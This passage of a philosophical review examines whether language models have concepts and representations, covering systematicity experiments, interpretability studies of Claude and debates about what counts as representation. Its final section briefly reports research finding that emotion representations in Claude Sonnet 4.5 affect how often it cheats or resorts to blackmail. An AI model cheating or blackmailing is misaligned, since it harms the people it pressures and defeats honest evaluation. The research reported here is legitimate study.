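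Requiring only an inferential role also fails to exclude the representation of /r/. The listener's state for /r/ leads to the state for "rock" and away from the state for "lock", which is a sort of inferential role. But it seems to lack the connection to the rest of the listener's thoughts that recombination requires.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used a closely related idea in 1988 to argue that neural networks are not good models of the mind. They called it systematicity. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, restate the argument, which we can break into five steps:

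1. Some mental abilities come together. Anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann".
2. This is not an accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. A symbolic system explains it by default. It represents the first sentence with a structure like $I(a,b,c)$, whose parts are symbols for introducing and for each person. A system with these parts can also build $I(b,c,a)$.
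4. A neural network doesn't have to represent the sentence by representing its parts. So nothing about neural networks in general guarantees that one which can represent the first sentence can also represent the second.
5. So neural networks don't explain systematicity, unless they do it by implementing a symbolic system.

Evans's generality constraint concerns what a thinker must be able to do to have a concept. With the systematicity argument, Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain why any mind that can think that Ann introduced Bill to Claire can also think that Claire introduced Bill to Ann. If a network satisfied Evans's constraint by luck, they would still say that nobody had explained its abilities.

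Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate this with a language that has only four sentences, $aRa$, $aRb$, $bRa$ and $bRb$. A mind could store them as a list, which may even be the most efficient way, and its behaviour would be perfectly systematic. But the list wouldn't explain why every speaker of this language should have all four sentences, since a list of three would work just as well.

Critics have questioned the first step, because people may be less systematic than it implies. The third step also depends heavily on the words "by default", because someone could design a symbolic system in which $a$ can only come first, as Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge. They reply that such a system would need an extra rule, which would itself need justification.

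Paul Smolensky responded to the fourth step by showing how a network could represent parts. The difficulty is easy to see if a network simply adds together the vectors for the parts of a thought:

$$\text{Anji} + \text{loves} + \text{Bryce} = \text{Bryce} + \text{loves} + \text{Anji}$$

The sum contains all the right concepts but has lost who loves whom. Smolensky proposed combining each vector with another for its role, using an operation called the tensor product. Let Anji be $(1,0)$ and Bryce be $(0,1)$, and let the role of lover be $(1,0)$ and the role of loved be $(0,1)$. The tensor product of two vectors is a table with every product of their entries, so the two thoughts become

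$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

with a row for each person and a column for each role. Now the thoughts are different, and a network could still read off each person and each role. Smolensky agreed with Fodor and Pylyshyn that systematicity takes considerable ingenuity to produce in a network, whereas a symbolic system has it almost for free.

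### Teaching a network to recombine

Lake and Baroni tried to produce systematicity through training, without adding anything to a standard transformer. They first tested people. Twenty-five participants learned a small invented language in which words stand for coloured circles or for ways of arranging them. The words varied between participants, but one version went like this:

| Instruction | Output | What the new word does |
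|---|---|---|
| dax | red | names a colour |
| wif | green | names a colour |
| lug | blue | names a colour |
| dax fep | red red red | "fep" repeats the colour before it three times |
| wif blicket dax | green red green | "blicket" puts the first colour on both sides of the second |
| dax kiki lug | blue red | "kiki" swaps what comes before and after it |

Participants saw 14 examples and then had to work out ten new instructions, such as "wif blicket dax kiki lug", for which the right answer is blue, green, red, green. They answered correctly 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any they had seen. Many of their mistakes followed a pattern. For example, they sometimes gave one circle for each word, as though "fep" were the name of a colour.

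Lake and Baroni trained the network, which had only about 1.4 million parameters, on 100,000 small languages of this kind, each with randomly generated rules. Given the examples and a new instruction, the network had to produce the output. Because the words meant something different in each language, it couldn't memorise them and had to use the examples. They then froze its weights and tested it on the language that people had learned, whose rules had not appeared in training. The best of their networks got every instruction right when they took its most probable answer. When they sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities, it was right 82.4% of the time, very close to the figure for people.

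The close match to people is less surprising given that Lake and Baroni deliberately included wrong answers in the training, of the kinds people give and at about the rate people give them. But the perfect score shows that the network could apply the rules to new combinations. They also tested the method on SCAN, a standard set of tasks in which a network turns commands like "walk twice" into actions. In one test, the training examples include "jump" only on its own, and the network then has to carry out commands such as "jump around right twice". An ordinary transformer failed 99.27% of the time, while their method failed 0.22% of the time. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans and neural networks* also reports that a network with similar training could handle combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its examples.

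Lake and Baroni reported that the method was always wrong on SCAN commands that needed longer outputs than any in training, and on three types of new sentence structure in another benchmark. They concluded that the network can generalise to new items within the kind of task it has practised, but not to new kinds of task.

### Small changes to the grammar

Goodale and Mascarenhas ran further tests on a version of Lake and Baroni's network that was trained only on correct answers. They looked at how well it could use a colour word that appeared only by itself in its examples.

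One test used the same examples as before with 100 new, randomly generated instructions, each tried with every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 of the instructions right under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

Goodale and Mascarenhas examined one instruction in detail. It has the form "red surround blue after blue thrice", where blue is the colour shown only on its own, and the correct answer is three blue circles followed by red, blue, red. The network got this right 46% of the time, although it succeeded on "blue surround blue after blue thrice", which Lake and Baroni had tested. Goodale and Mascarenhas compare this to understanding "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Dan introduced Claire to Ann". However, the answer to the second instruction is six blue circles, so a network that got the order wrong could still answer correctly, and the original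 test may have been too easy to reveal the problem.

Success also depended on things that should be irrelevant. The network got the difficult instruction right 62% of the time when the colour shown on its own was green, but only 16% when it was yellow. Lake suggested shuffling the examples, in case the problem came from one particular order. This raised the overall success rate to 64%, but the network still did much worse with yellow than with the other colours.

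Finally, Goodale and Mascarenhas changed the rules themselves. The training rules produced outputs of two to eight circles, and the network could learn new words for repeating a colour any number of times in that range, though it got worse as the number grew. It couldn't learn words for repeating a colour once or nine times. When they trained a new network without any rules of length four, it couldn't reliably learn to repeat something four times, even though it could learn three and five.

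Lake and Baroni's caveats would lead us to expect some of these results, since a rule for nine repetitions falls outside the training range. The effect of colour is more surprising. It suggests that the network hadn't learned to treat colour words as interchangeable, which is the main thing the generality constraint requires.

One could reply that networks need only be as systematic as people are in practice, and people also make mistakes. For example, a bad experience with someone called Bill might make a person slower to understand a sentence about him. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that performance can be worse than the underlying ability, but argue that the version they tested, trained only on correct answers, should show the ability most clearly. They didn't test people on the new instructions, though they strongly suspect that people would do better. This seems likely for the missing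 rule of length four, but the more complicated instructions would be worth testing on people, since participants made mistakes on about a fifth of the original ones.

Other research suggests that the variety of the training data matters a lot. Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, trained several types of network on pairs of commands such as "squat twice and crawl". One verb never appeared in one of the two slots in training but always appeared there in the test. The researchers varied the entropy of the verbs in the other slot, from zero when it always contained the same verb to 3 bits when all eight verbs were equally common. The networks did better on the test as the entropy rose, even without any special design, and the improvement was not explained by a larger number of distinct examples.

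Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that this still doesn't explain systematicity, because a network with less varied training would not have it. But perhaps the explanation doesn't have to come from the network's design. If varied experience reliably makes networks systematic, and all people have varied experience, that would be an explanation of a kind. Lake and Baroni suggest that children might also become more systematic through practice. However, the evidence doesn't yet show that any amount of varied training produces the reliability that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument attributes to people.

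All of these networks are very small and learned artificial languages. Goodale and Mascarenhas cite a score of 58% for GPT-4 on Lake and Baroni's task, but that model dates from 2023. A current language model can easily identify who loves whom in "Anji loves Bryce" and "Bryce loves Anji". It is harder to find out whether the model does so by reusing the same internal state for Anji in both sentences.

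### States that a model can put into words

A study of Anthropic's Claude models comes closer to answering this, although that wasn't its aim. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for internal states that a model could put into words if the occasion arose, then tested whether the model also uses those states for reasoning. This bears on deliberate thought, since the problem with the listener's /r/ is that it is available only for hearing.

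Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to an activation affects what the model will say, now or later in the text. For layer $\ell$ it uses the average

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at position $t$ and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the activation in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. Combining $J_\ell$ with the weights that turn the last layer into word probabilities gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Averaging matters because it picks out directions that generally make the model more likely to say "spider", for example, and not ones that do so only in one particular sentence.

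To test what these directions do, Gurnee and colleagues swapped their strengths. If an activation has a strength of 5 for "France" and 1 for "China", the swap makes it 1 for "France" and 5 for "China" and leaves everything else unchanged. After the swap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed prompts about France's capital, language and continent with the answers for China, so a single edit had the expected effect on three different operations.

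This resembles the generality constraint, with each country as an individual and each question as a property. The swap made the right answer the most likely one in 76 of 192 trials across countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101. Most failures involved concepts whose direction had been weak before the swap, such as numbers. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or its representations of them don't align with the directions for number words.

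The experiment most relevant to the /r/ problem concerns line lengths. When Claude continues a text with short lines, it has to track how many characters it has written so that it can start a new line in the right place. While it did this, no number words appeared among the strongest directions, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not change where the lines ended. But when the researchers asked how long a line was, number words did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. They also appeared when the researchers asked for the number's first letter, and the swap changed "F" to "S".

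So the model seems to have one state that tracks line length and guides line breaks, much as the listener's state for /r/ guides hearing. When a question requires it, the model also produces a second state that it can report and use in another calculation, which makes this state a better candidate for a concept. Removing the ten strongest directions at each position had similarly selective effects. The model could still classify a text's sentiment, but lost nearly all of its ability to answer questions that needed an unstated intermediate step. It did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its working, perhaps because the text then held the intermediate results.

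These experiments don't show free recombination. The training data probably included the capitals and languages of all these countries, so the model could answer correctly for China after the swap without forming a new thought. The lens also produces only a list of words. Gurnee and colleagues point out that if "spider", "legs" and "eight" all appear, the list doesn't show how the model binds them. For the same reason, the lens couldn't distinguish Anji's loving Bryce from Bryce's loving Anji. A more direct test would use a relation between these people that wasn't in the training data, change only who has which role, and check whether every later answer changes to match. The lens also misses concepts without a single-token name, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its output.

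The study takes its name from global workspace theory, which says that the brain makes information conscious by making it available to many specialised processes at once. Two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory are enthusiastic about the parallel, but in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) they also describe differences that matter for deliberation. The brain can keep a thought active through loops of neurons, while a transformer passes each token through its layers once and can extend its thinking only by writing more text. The collection also contains Neel Nanda's replication of some of the findings on another company's model, and a commentary by Patrick Butlin and others, who are unsure about parts of the case for a workspace. Whether the model is conscious is a separate question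 from whether it has concepts, unless we require concepts to occur in conscious thought.

### Features as concepts

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) sets a lower standard. It argues that language models have features that work like human concepts in relevant respects, and that forming such features is a basic kind of understanding, which it calls conceptual understanding. To predict text well, a model has to learn to connect different inputs about the same thing, such as the phrase "San Francisco's most famous landmark" and a photograph of an orange bridge, to one internal representation. That representation then helps it produce the right output.

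The main example in *Scaling Monosemanticity* is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Its strongest activations occurred only for this bridge, which suggests that it doesn't represent bridges or landmarks in general. The paper takes the feature's effects on the model's output as evidence that the feature matters. Other features are more abstract, such as one for transport infrastructure that responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes.

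Beckmann and Queloz distinguish this from two further kinds of understanding. A model understands the state of the world when it connects features to represent facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. It has principled understanding when it finds a rule that explains many facts and no longer needs to memorise each one. In their view, models' understanding is still very different from ours, because models often use several mechanisms in parallel for the same task.

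Beckmann and Queloz's account of conceptual understanding covers what earlier sections called reliable presence, abstraction and causal role. But the listener's representation of /r/ also connects many different inputs, from a child's voice to a bad telephone line, and helps the listener recognise the right word, so by this standard it would count as a concept. Beckmann and Queloz could accept that, since they claim only a functional analogy, but then hearing would already involve "conceptual understanding".

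Their second kind of understanding seems closer to what we want, because it involves combining representations. But a stored connection between Michael Jordan and basketball is not enough. Someone who has a concept of Michael Jordan can also wonder whether he was ever a plumber, a false idea that few people have ever written about. To show that a feature is a concept in the stronger sense, researchers would need to find that the same feature is used in thoughts like this one.

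### Narrow and rich definitions

Shea argues in *Concepts at the Interface* that human concepts combine with each other and also connect to special-purpose systems, such as those for vision, movement and space. For example, someone wondering whether a sofa will fit through a door can use the concept of a sofa to imagine turning it on its side. In a commentary on the book, the philosopher Sarah Fisher pointed out that language models seem to lack many of these systems. They don't appear to have representations for sensing and moving or a map of space, and it isn't clear whether they can evaluate things, let alone have feelings about them. So if concepts must connect to such systems, language models don't have concepts.

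Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, agrees that current models can't run the kinds of simulation that people do, but he is less sure that they have nothing similar. A model that has learned which colours resemble which may have a special-purpose representation of colour, and could perhaps run simulations in it. Developers could also add some of the missing abilities by connecting a model to video or a robot.

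Shea doesn't think Fisher's question has a single answer, because "concept" is a theoretical term we can define in different ways. A rich definition would require all the abilities Shea describes in people, including working memory, the ability to direct attention towards a goal and suppress distractions, and some way of monitoring one's own thinking. A narrow definition might require only that the representations can combine for any purpose. Young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals would then count as having concepts. But we couldn't assume that anything with concepts can reason as powerfully as people do, since that depends on the other abilities.

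He points to examples of concepts, the elements of the thoughts people have when they deliberate, and then investigates what they are like. He doesn't always treat free recombination as part of the definition. These elements might turn out not to recombine freely, and people might only appear flexible because they make clever inferences between several more limited systems. In that case, we would have been wrong about what concepts are like, but we would still have been talking about the same things.

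Edouard Machery goes further and proposes dropping the notion of a concept altogether. Psychologists have applied it to prototypes, exemplars and theories, which store different kinds of information and may have little in common. If so, a general claim about "concepts" will hold for only some of them. On this view, psychologists would do better to study each kind separately.

Machery's argument is a good one against using "concept" for conceptions, but it's less persuasive against using it for representations, as Shea does. Someone who thinks of penguins in several ways may still have a single representation of penguins that they reuse in different thoughts. The argument would be stronger if people turned out to have only a separate representation for each way of thinking.

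A neural network could similarly use one state for danger when giving medical advice and an unrelated one when discussing mountaineering. If nothing connected them, it would be misleading to talk about *the* concept of danger in that network. We could still say which tasks each state affects, which is often more informative than calling either state a concept.

The narrow definition still seems worth keeping, because it distinguishes the state that guides Claude's line breaks from the one it uses to report the length of a line. Researchers who use the definition should say which combinations they have tested. Claude's representation of France, for example, has been tested in combinations such as questions about the country's capital, language and continent, but not yet in a thought where it matters whether France acts or is acted on.

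## Whether meeting the criteria is enough for representation

Some crickets turn away when they hear the ultrasound of a hunting bat. The ultrasound makes a neuron called AN2 fire, and this firing is both necessary and sufficient to start the turn.

The cricket neuron AN2 largely meets the criteria that Harding and Yetman proposed. Its firing carries information about bats, the cricket uses this information to escape, and a loudspeaker playing ultrasound would presumably cause a false alarm. But we can fully explain this behavior without mentioning representation, by saying that a sound makes the neuron fire and the neuron makes the cricket turn. If AN2 counts as a representation, perhaps the criteria are too easy to meet.

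### Ramsey's job description challenge

The philosopher William Ramsey raised this worry about cognitive science in general in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). He argued that anyone who calls a state a representation has to explain how it does the job of one, a demand philosophers call the job description challenge. A state that carries information and has effects is only a causal relay unless its content also matters to how the system works, or at least to our best explanation of how it works.

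Ramsey mainly criticized what he called the receptor notion, on which a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* describes a receptor as something "set up to be set off by a stimulus". According to Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* (2018), Ramsey thought that scientists rely on this notion when they ascribe representations to edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex and to the Venus flytrap's prey-detecting mechanism. The flytrap example makes the problem with the notion clear, since few people would say that a plant represents flies.

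He did accept the representations in classical computational theories, such as symbols that stand for numbers in a calculation, and internal models that work like maps. But he thought that theories based on neural networks mostly involve relays. He compared the situation to astronomy after Copernicus. When people believed that the stars circled the Earth every day, they needed solid spheres to explain why the stars kept their relative positions. Copernicus proposed that the Earth rotates, so the stars no longer needed anything to carry them, but he and others kept the spheres anyway.

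One reply is that representations explain robust behaviour, such as that of Shea's squirrel, which can get to a bird feeder by many routes. Yetman points out that an explanation in terms of muscles and neurons would be different for each route. If the squirrel represents the feeder and the layout of the garden, one explanation covers every route, and it also suggests what the squirrel will do when we block its usual branch. Yetman adds that this kind of unity isn't enough by itself, because "what happens, happens" also covers every route but doesn't explain any of them.

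This reply does little to support counting AN2 as a representation, because the causal explanation of the cricket's behaviour is already short and unified. Ward (2026) proposes a related test for states that direct behaviour, such as goals. They are representations only if they can help bring about an outcome through different sorts of behaviour. The squirrel's goal passes this test because the squirrel can climb, jump or go round. AN2 would be a better candidate if its firing also made the cricket hide or fall silent, depending on the circumstances.

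Others defend the looser usage. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, argue that scientists use the word liberally because nobody knows in advance which properties will help explain cognition. Akagi keeps the receptor notion but restricts it to systems that we think of as organisms. This restriction may describe how biologists talk, but it gives little guidance about language models, since people disagree about whether to think of them as organisms.

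Ramsey's challenge also applies to features in a network. Suppose a feature fires on the word "explosive", and its only effect is to make a standard warning more likely. That looks like a relay, even if the feature is reliable and removing it makes the warning disappear. A feature that fires on many kinds of danger, and affects medical advice, travel plans and story plots in ways appropriate to each, is more like the squirrel's map. Most steering experiments test only one or two effects, so they don't distinguish these cases well. There may also be no sharp boundary between them, because behaviour can be more or less robust.

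### The steam governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that a system can produce robust behaviour without representations. His example was the centrifugal governor, which James Watt used to keep steam engines at a constant speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged, weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

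An engineer could do the same job with a computer that measures the speed, compares it with a target, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. That device would need a number that stands for the speed. Watt's governor has no such number and no separate steps. Van Gelder described it with an equation for the angle $\theta$ between the arms and the spindle:

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2\cos\theta\sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

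Here $\omega$ is the engine's speed, $n$ is the gearing, $g$ is gravity, $l$ is the length of the arms and $r$ is friction at the hinges. The speed changes the arms' angle, the angle changes the valve's opening, and the opening changes the speed, all at the same time. Van Gelder thought "represents" was too simple a word for this mutual dependence, and that much of cognition might work similarly.

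But at a steady speed the angle does carry precise information. Setting the rates of change to zero gives

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{l\,n^2\omega^2}$$

If the governor's arms are half a metre long, their angle is about 38 degrees when the spindle turns at 5 radians per second and about 57 degrees at 6. William Bechtel replied to van Gelder in 1998 that the angle stands in for the speed and that the valve uses it that way. This seems right, since Watt needed something that varied with speed and could move a valve. But if that is enough for representation, Ramsey's worry applies again. If it isn't, the governor shows that robust behaviour doesn't require representations.

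Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio had already suggested in 1994 that some tasks are "representation-hungry" because they involve things that are absent, imaginary or very abstract. Unlike the governor, which is always in contact with the speed it controls, a mouse planning a route isn't in contact with the places it will pass. Baker and colleagues cite work on mice in which place cells, neurons that normally fire at particular locations, seem to represent paths through a maze that the mouse has never taken. This activity is much harder to explain as a response to the present environment.

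Language models do many tasks of this second kind. When a prompt gives the dose of a painkiller without stating that the dose is dangerous, the model must somehow connect the number to the danger. Van Gelder's approach also has an odd consequence for networks, because we already have their equations. For any given prompt, the weights determine every activation and output probability, so the causal account is complete. Yet researchers still can't tell from the weights how a model will respond to a prompt about a new overdose, so they look for higher-level descriptions.

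### Content as a gloss

Another objection is that content never contributes to behaviour, even in complicated systems. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and Mental Representation*, reports a version of this from Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who argue that the structures in question do not contribute to behaviour *as representations*. Frances Egan accepts something close to this but still uses the word "representation". On her view, a computational theory of the brain specifies a mathematical function and how the brain computes it. She treats claims about content as a gloss that connects the mathematics to the ability we wanted to explain.

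For example, one theory of how people reach for a cup is that the brain computes the difference between two vectors. If the cup is at $(30, 40)$ and the hand is at $(10, 15)$, the result is $(20, 25)$. According to Egan, the theory proper is about subtraction, and we add that the vectors represent the positions of the cup and the hand to make clear how subtraction helps someone pick up a cup. The same circuit could subtract something else if it were connected to other inputs.

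Suppose two researchers agree about when a feature in a language model fires and what it does, but one says it represents danger and the other says it represents a frightened tone. For Egan, they aren't disagreeing about a further fact inside the network. Someone who studies the model's medical advice might reasonably choose "danger", while someone who studies its fiction might choose "frightened tone". In practice, the researchers would probably also disagree about when the feature fires or what it does, because their labels suggest different predictions about a calmly worded description of a lethal dose. They can test these predictions, and their disagreement would be purely about the gloss only if it survived every such test.

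Rosa Cao, one of Baker's co-authors, takes a pragmatic view that ties representation to use. Yetman quotes her as saying that changing a representation should change later behaviour "in intelligible ways relating to the putative content". On this view, the two researchers should change the feature and see which label better explains the results. If strengthening it makes the model recommend an ambulance in the same calm tone, "danger" is the more useful label, but if it only adds exclamation marks, "frightened tone" is more useful. A label that correlates well with the feature is of little use if it doesn't help anyone predict the effects of changing the feature.

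### Are language models look-up tables?

Some critics think that language models don't need representations at all because they mostly repeat patterns from their training data. Emily Bender and colleagues described a model in 2021 as a system for "haphazardly stitching together" sequences it has observed. Yetman points out that this could just describe the task of producing probable text. But it could also be a claim about how models do the task, namely by picking outputs from a huge look-up table. He argues against the second claim roughly as follows:

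1. A model's behaviour comes either from look-up tables or from processing that uses representations, because there is no other serious candidate.
2. A look-up table can return only what is already in it, so it can't deal with new inputs. For example, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12.
3. Models sometimes deal well with inputs unlike those in their training data.
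4. So they don't use look-up tables in those cases.
5. So they probably use representations in those cases.

His evidence for the third step is that Othello-GPT made legal moves in parts of the game missing from its training data, and that a language model named colours about as well after researchers rotated the colour space. He accepts that models also memorise a lot, and cites evidence that larger models memorise more.

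An exact table is implausible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token inputs, and no model has nearly enough parameters to store an answer for each. But a sceptic can propose a less exact table, which groups similar inputs and gives them similar outputs. In Yetman's example, a program translates English words into French by comparing pairs of letters. It has stored "kitten" as *ki, it, tt, te, en*, with the translation "chaton". The new word "kitty" shares three of these pairs, so the program correctly translates it as "chaton" too.

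Yetman replies that the groups themselves represent features of the input, so the sceptic has only described how a representational system might work. But the groups represent spelling, so the program would also translate "kitchen" as "chaton", because it too shares three pairs with "kitten". If a language model worked like this, it would have representations in Yetman's sense, but most critics would feel they had won the argument.

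Yetman has a similar answer for the writer Ted Chiang, who compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. Yetman thinks compressing text is one way a model could form useful representations. That may be true, but a JPEG compresses a picture of a horse without any part of the file standing for the horse.

The first step of the argument seems the weakest. Watt's governor can handle new loads without a look-up table, and if van Gelder is right, it has no representations either. Simple tricks can also work in new situations. Yetman himself imagines a driver, Maha, who collects her children from school by a new route. She may have a map, or she may have turned right at every junction, which happens to lead to the school. Researchers found that BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another partly by checking whether they share words. This works for many new sentences, but it would also imply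 that "the cat chased the dog" follows from "the dog chased the cat".

Yetman agrees that behaviour alone can't settle the question, so he also relies on interventions. The best evidence is still the experiment in which researchers changed Othello-GPT's record of one square and its predicted moves changed to match. But the network doesn't always use its record of the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game it often computes its next move before it has computed the state of the board, probably because almost every empty square is legal by then. Yetman's conclusion that *some* of the network's behaviour depends on representations is well supported, but it gives little indication of how much of a large language model's behaviour does.

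In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) reach a similar conclusion by arguing that language models satisfy key conditions of several theories of representation, including theories based on information, causes, structure and biological function. The claim that models have representations therefore depends less on any one theory, though the theories could still differ on what a given state represents. Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about attributing minds to models, because they find the evidence inconclusive on whether models have stable dispositions to act, as creatures with beliefs and desires do.

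### Tacit knowledge

There may be a middle position between look-up tables and representations. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that models can have tacit knowledge, a notion she takes from the philosopher Martin Davies. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores and consults the rule, and merely conforms to the rule if its behaviour fits it. A network that sorts cats from dogs might conform both to a rule about ears and to a rule about pupils, so conformity reveals little about how the network works. Tacit knowledge requires more than conformity, but it doesn't require the system to store the rule.

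Davies set three conditions:

- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs have meanings.
- Causal systematicity: when several inputs lead to outputs according to a common pattern of meaning, a common internal cause is responsible for all of them.
- Syntactic structure: those inputs share some property that brings the common cause into play.

A network that answers "Paris" to many differently worded questions about where the Eiffel Tower is might have memorised an answer to each question separately, or it might process all the questions through one internal mechanism. An intervention can distinguish these possibilities, because changing a shared mechanism will change every answer, while changing one memorised answer will leave the others the same.

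Budding finds what she describes as preliminary evidence of a shared mechanism in work by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They edited a language model so that its output placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The change carried over to paraphrases, and the model also produced text in which someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate.

Davies himself thought that neural networks would fail the third condition, because a network's activity for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding relaxes the condition so that inputs with similar meanings only need to have similar vectors. This is reasonable, but similar vectors don't guarantee a single mechanism. In Opiełka and colleagues' experiments, the states that contributed most to producing antonyms differed greatly between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. So a model's tacit knowledge may cover only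 some ways of asking a question.

Budding also follows Davies in not requiring the common cause to have a meaning of its own. A network could therefore have tacit knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is without any internal state that represents this fact. This is another reason to doubt that a model that doesn't use a look-up table must be using representations.

### Three levels of representation

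Baker and colleagues think researchers often don't need to agree on one definition of representation. They distinguish four aspects of an internal state: whether it carries information, whether the information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system uses it. For example, information about the texture of a maze's walls doesn't help a rat find food, even if it is easy to read from the rat's brain. It becomes useful if the rat decides to climb out.

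They combine these aspects into three levels, which they present as suited to different questions and not as steps towards the truth.

| Level | What counts as a representation | Questions it helps to answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | Any state that varies with something, unless by coincidence | How do the layers of a network compress and rearrange their input? | Error, and which of many correlated things is the content |
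| 2. Usable | A state with useful information, a usable format, or both | How *could* the system do this task? Could engineers use the information, for example to control a robotic arm? | Whether the system uses the information |
| 3. Used | A state that affects later processing or behaviour | How *does* the system do the task? Which state caused a particular mistake? | States that will matter only after more learning |

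Research on the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces, shows how evidence for Level 2 differs from evidence for Level 3. If researchers can tell from brain scans whether someone is looking at a face, that supports a Level 2 claim. For Level 3, Baker and colleagues cite evidence that electrically stimulating the area makes people see something like a face, and that damage to it impairs face recognition but not other visual abilities.

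Level 3 isn't always the most useful level. Someone who has memorised a sentence in a foreign language without understanding it has a stored pattern that hardly affects their behaviour. Once they learn the language, the pattern lets them respond to what the sentence means. A researcher who studied only states already in use would miss the pattern before then. Training could produce similar states in a network, so developers have reason to look at what can be decoded as well as what currently drives the output.

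Some disputes about networks disappear once we separate the levels. If one researcher says that a layer represents danger because a linear probe can detect it there, and another denies this because removing the information doesn't change the network's behavior, they may still agree about every fact. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* similarly questions whether a network has one true set of features, and suggests that one way of dividing it into parts may be best for controlling outputs and another for detecting deception.

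But the levels don't settle Ramsey's challenge. AN2 and the arms of the governor both affect what happens next, so they seem to qualify as representations even at Level 3. Baker and colleagues don't claim to have settled whether science should describe the mind in terms of representations. Being so accommodating also has a practical danger, because a researcher can gather evidence at Level 1 and then write as though it supported a conclusion at Level 3. At a conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which level they used when thinking about representations and which in their publications. Some said they used a higher level in their thinking than in their publications, and nobody said the reverse. The poll was informal, and people may be poor judges of their own papers.

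### How researchers apply the word

Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, tested how researchers apply the word "representation" to particular cases. They recruited participants through online advertisements and 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and 736 people completed the survey. After exclusions, the analysis covered neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers.

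Each participant read about experiments in which part of the brain responded to pictures, mostly of faces. They then rated six descriptions of the response on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). The descriptions were that the brain activity represented the picture, carried information about it, was about it, responded to it, processed it or identified it. There were four studies, and in the first three Favela and Machery randomly varied one detail:

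- Scale: the response came from a single neuron or from a whole brain area. This made no significant difference.
- Specificity: the area responded only to faces, or to faces and houses. Participants agreed more with the descriptions overall when it responded only to faces. For "represents" alone, the difference was significant among psychologists but not among neuroscientists.
- Function: participants learned only that the area responded to faces, or also that it was part of a larger network. This had no significant effect on "represents".
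- Error: an area that normally responded to faces responded once to a house. Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny that it had misrepresented the house. Philosophers were less reluctant to call the response an error.

In the first study, neuroscientists and psychologists were willing to say that the brain responded to the pictures, processed them and carried information about them. Their average answer for "represents" was "neither agree nor disagree", and individual answers clustered around that midpoint. Yet when asked whether cognition involves representations, the overwhelming majority in all three disciplines said yes.

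Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation may be too imprecise to settle disputes about what a brain area represents. They suggest that researchers should either make it more precise or stop using it, but don't choose between the two. In *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, Ben Baker objects to treating the wide use of a word as a theoretical commitment when it isn't clear what its users are committed to. Richmond (2023), in another commentary, argues that it is premature to reject the concept just because it doesn't neatly separate representations from other brain activity.

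The middle answers may also have been sensible, because participants learned what made an area respond, and in one condition that it belonged to a larger network, but not what happened when someone silenced or stimulated it. Without that information, a neuroscientist with a precise concept at Level 3 would have had good reason to neither agree nor disagree. The result on error is also ambiguous, because a single response to a house could be random noise. A follow-up survey could describe the effects of an intervention, or an area that regularly responds to certain houses as it does to faces, and test whether participants still choose the middle answers.

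## Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a test case

Language model researchers can usually supply the evidence missing from Favela and Machery's survey, because they can change a model's internal state and observe the effects. In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotion concepts, such as desperation and calm, and that these representations affect which tasks it prefers and how often it cheats or resorts to blackmail. Their evidence bears on most of the criteria, and other researchers have since repeated or challenged parts of the work.

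### Making the vectors

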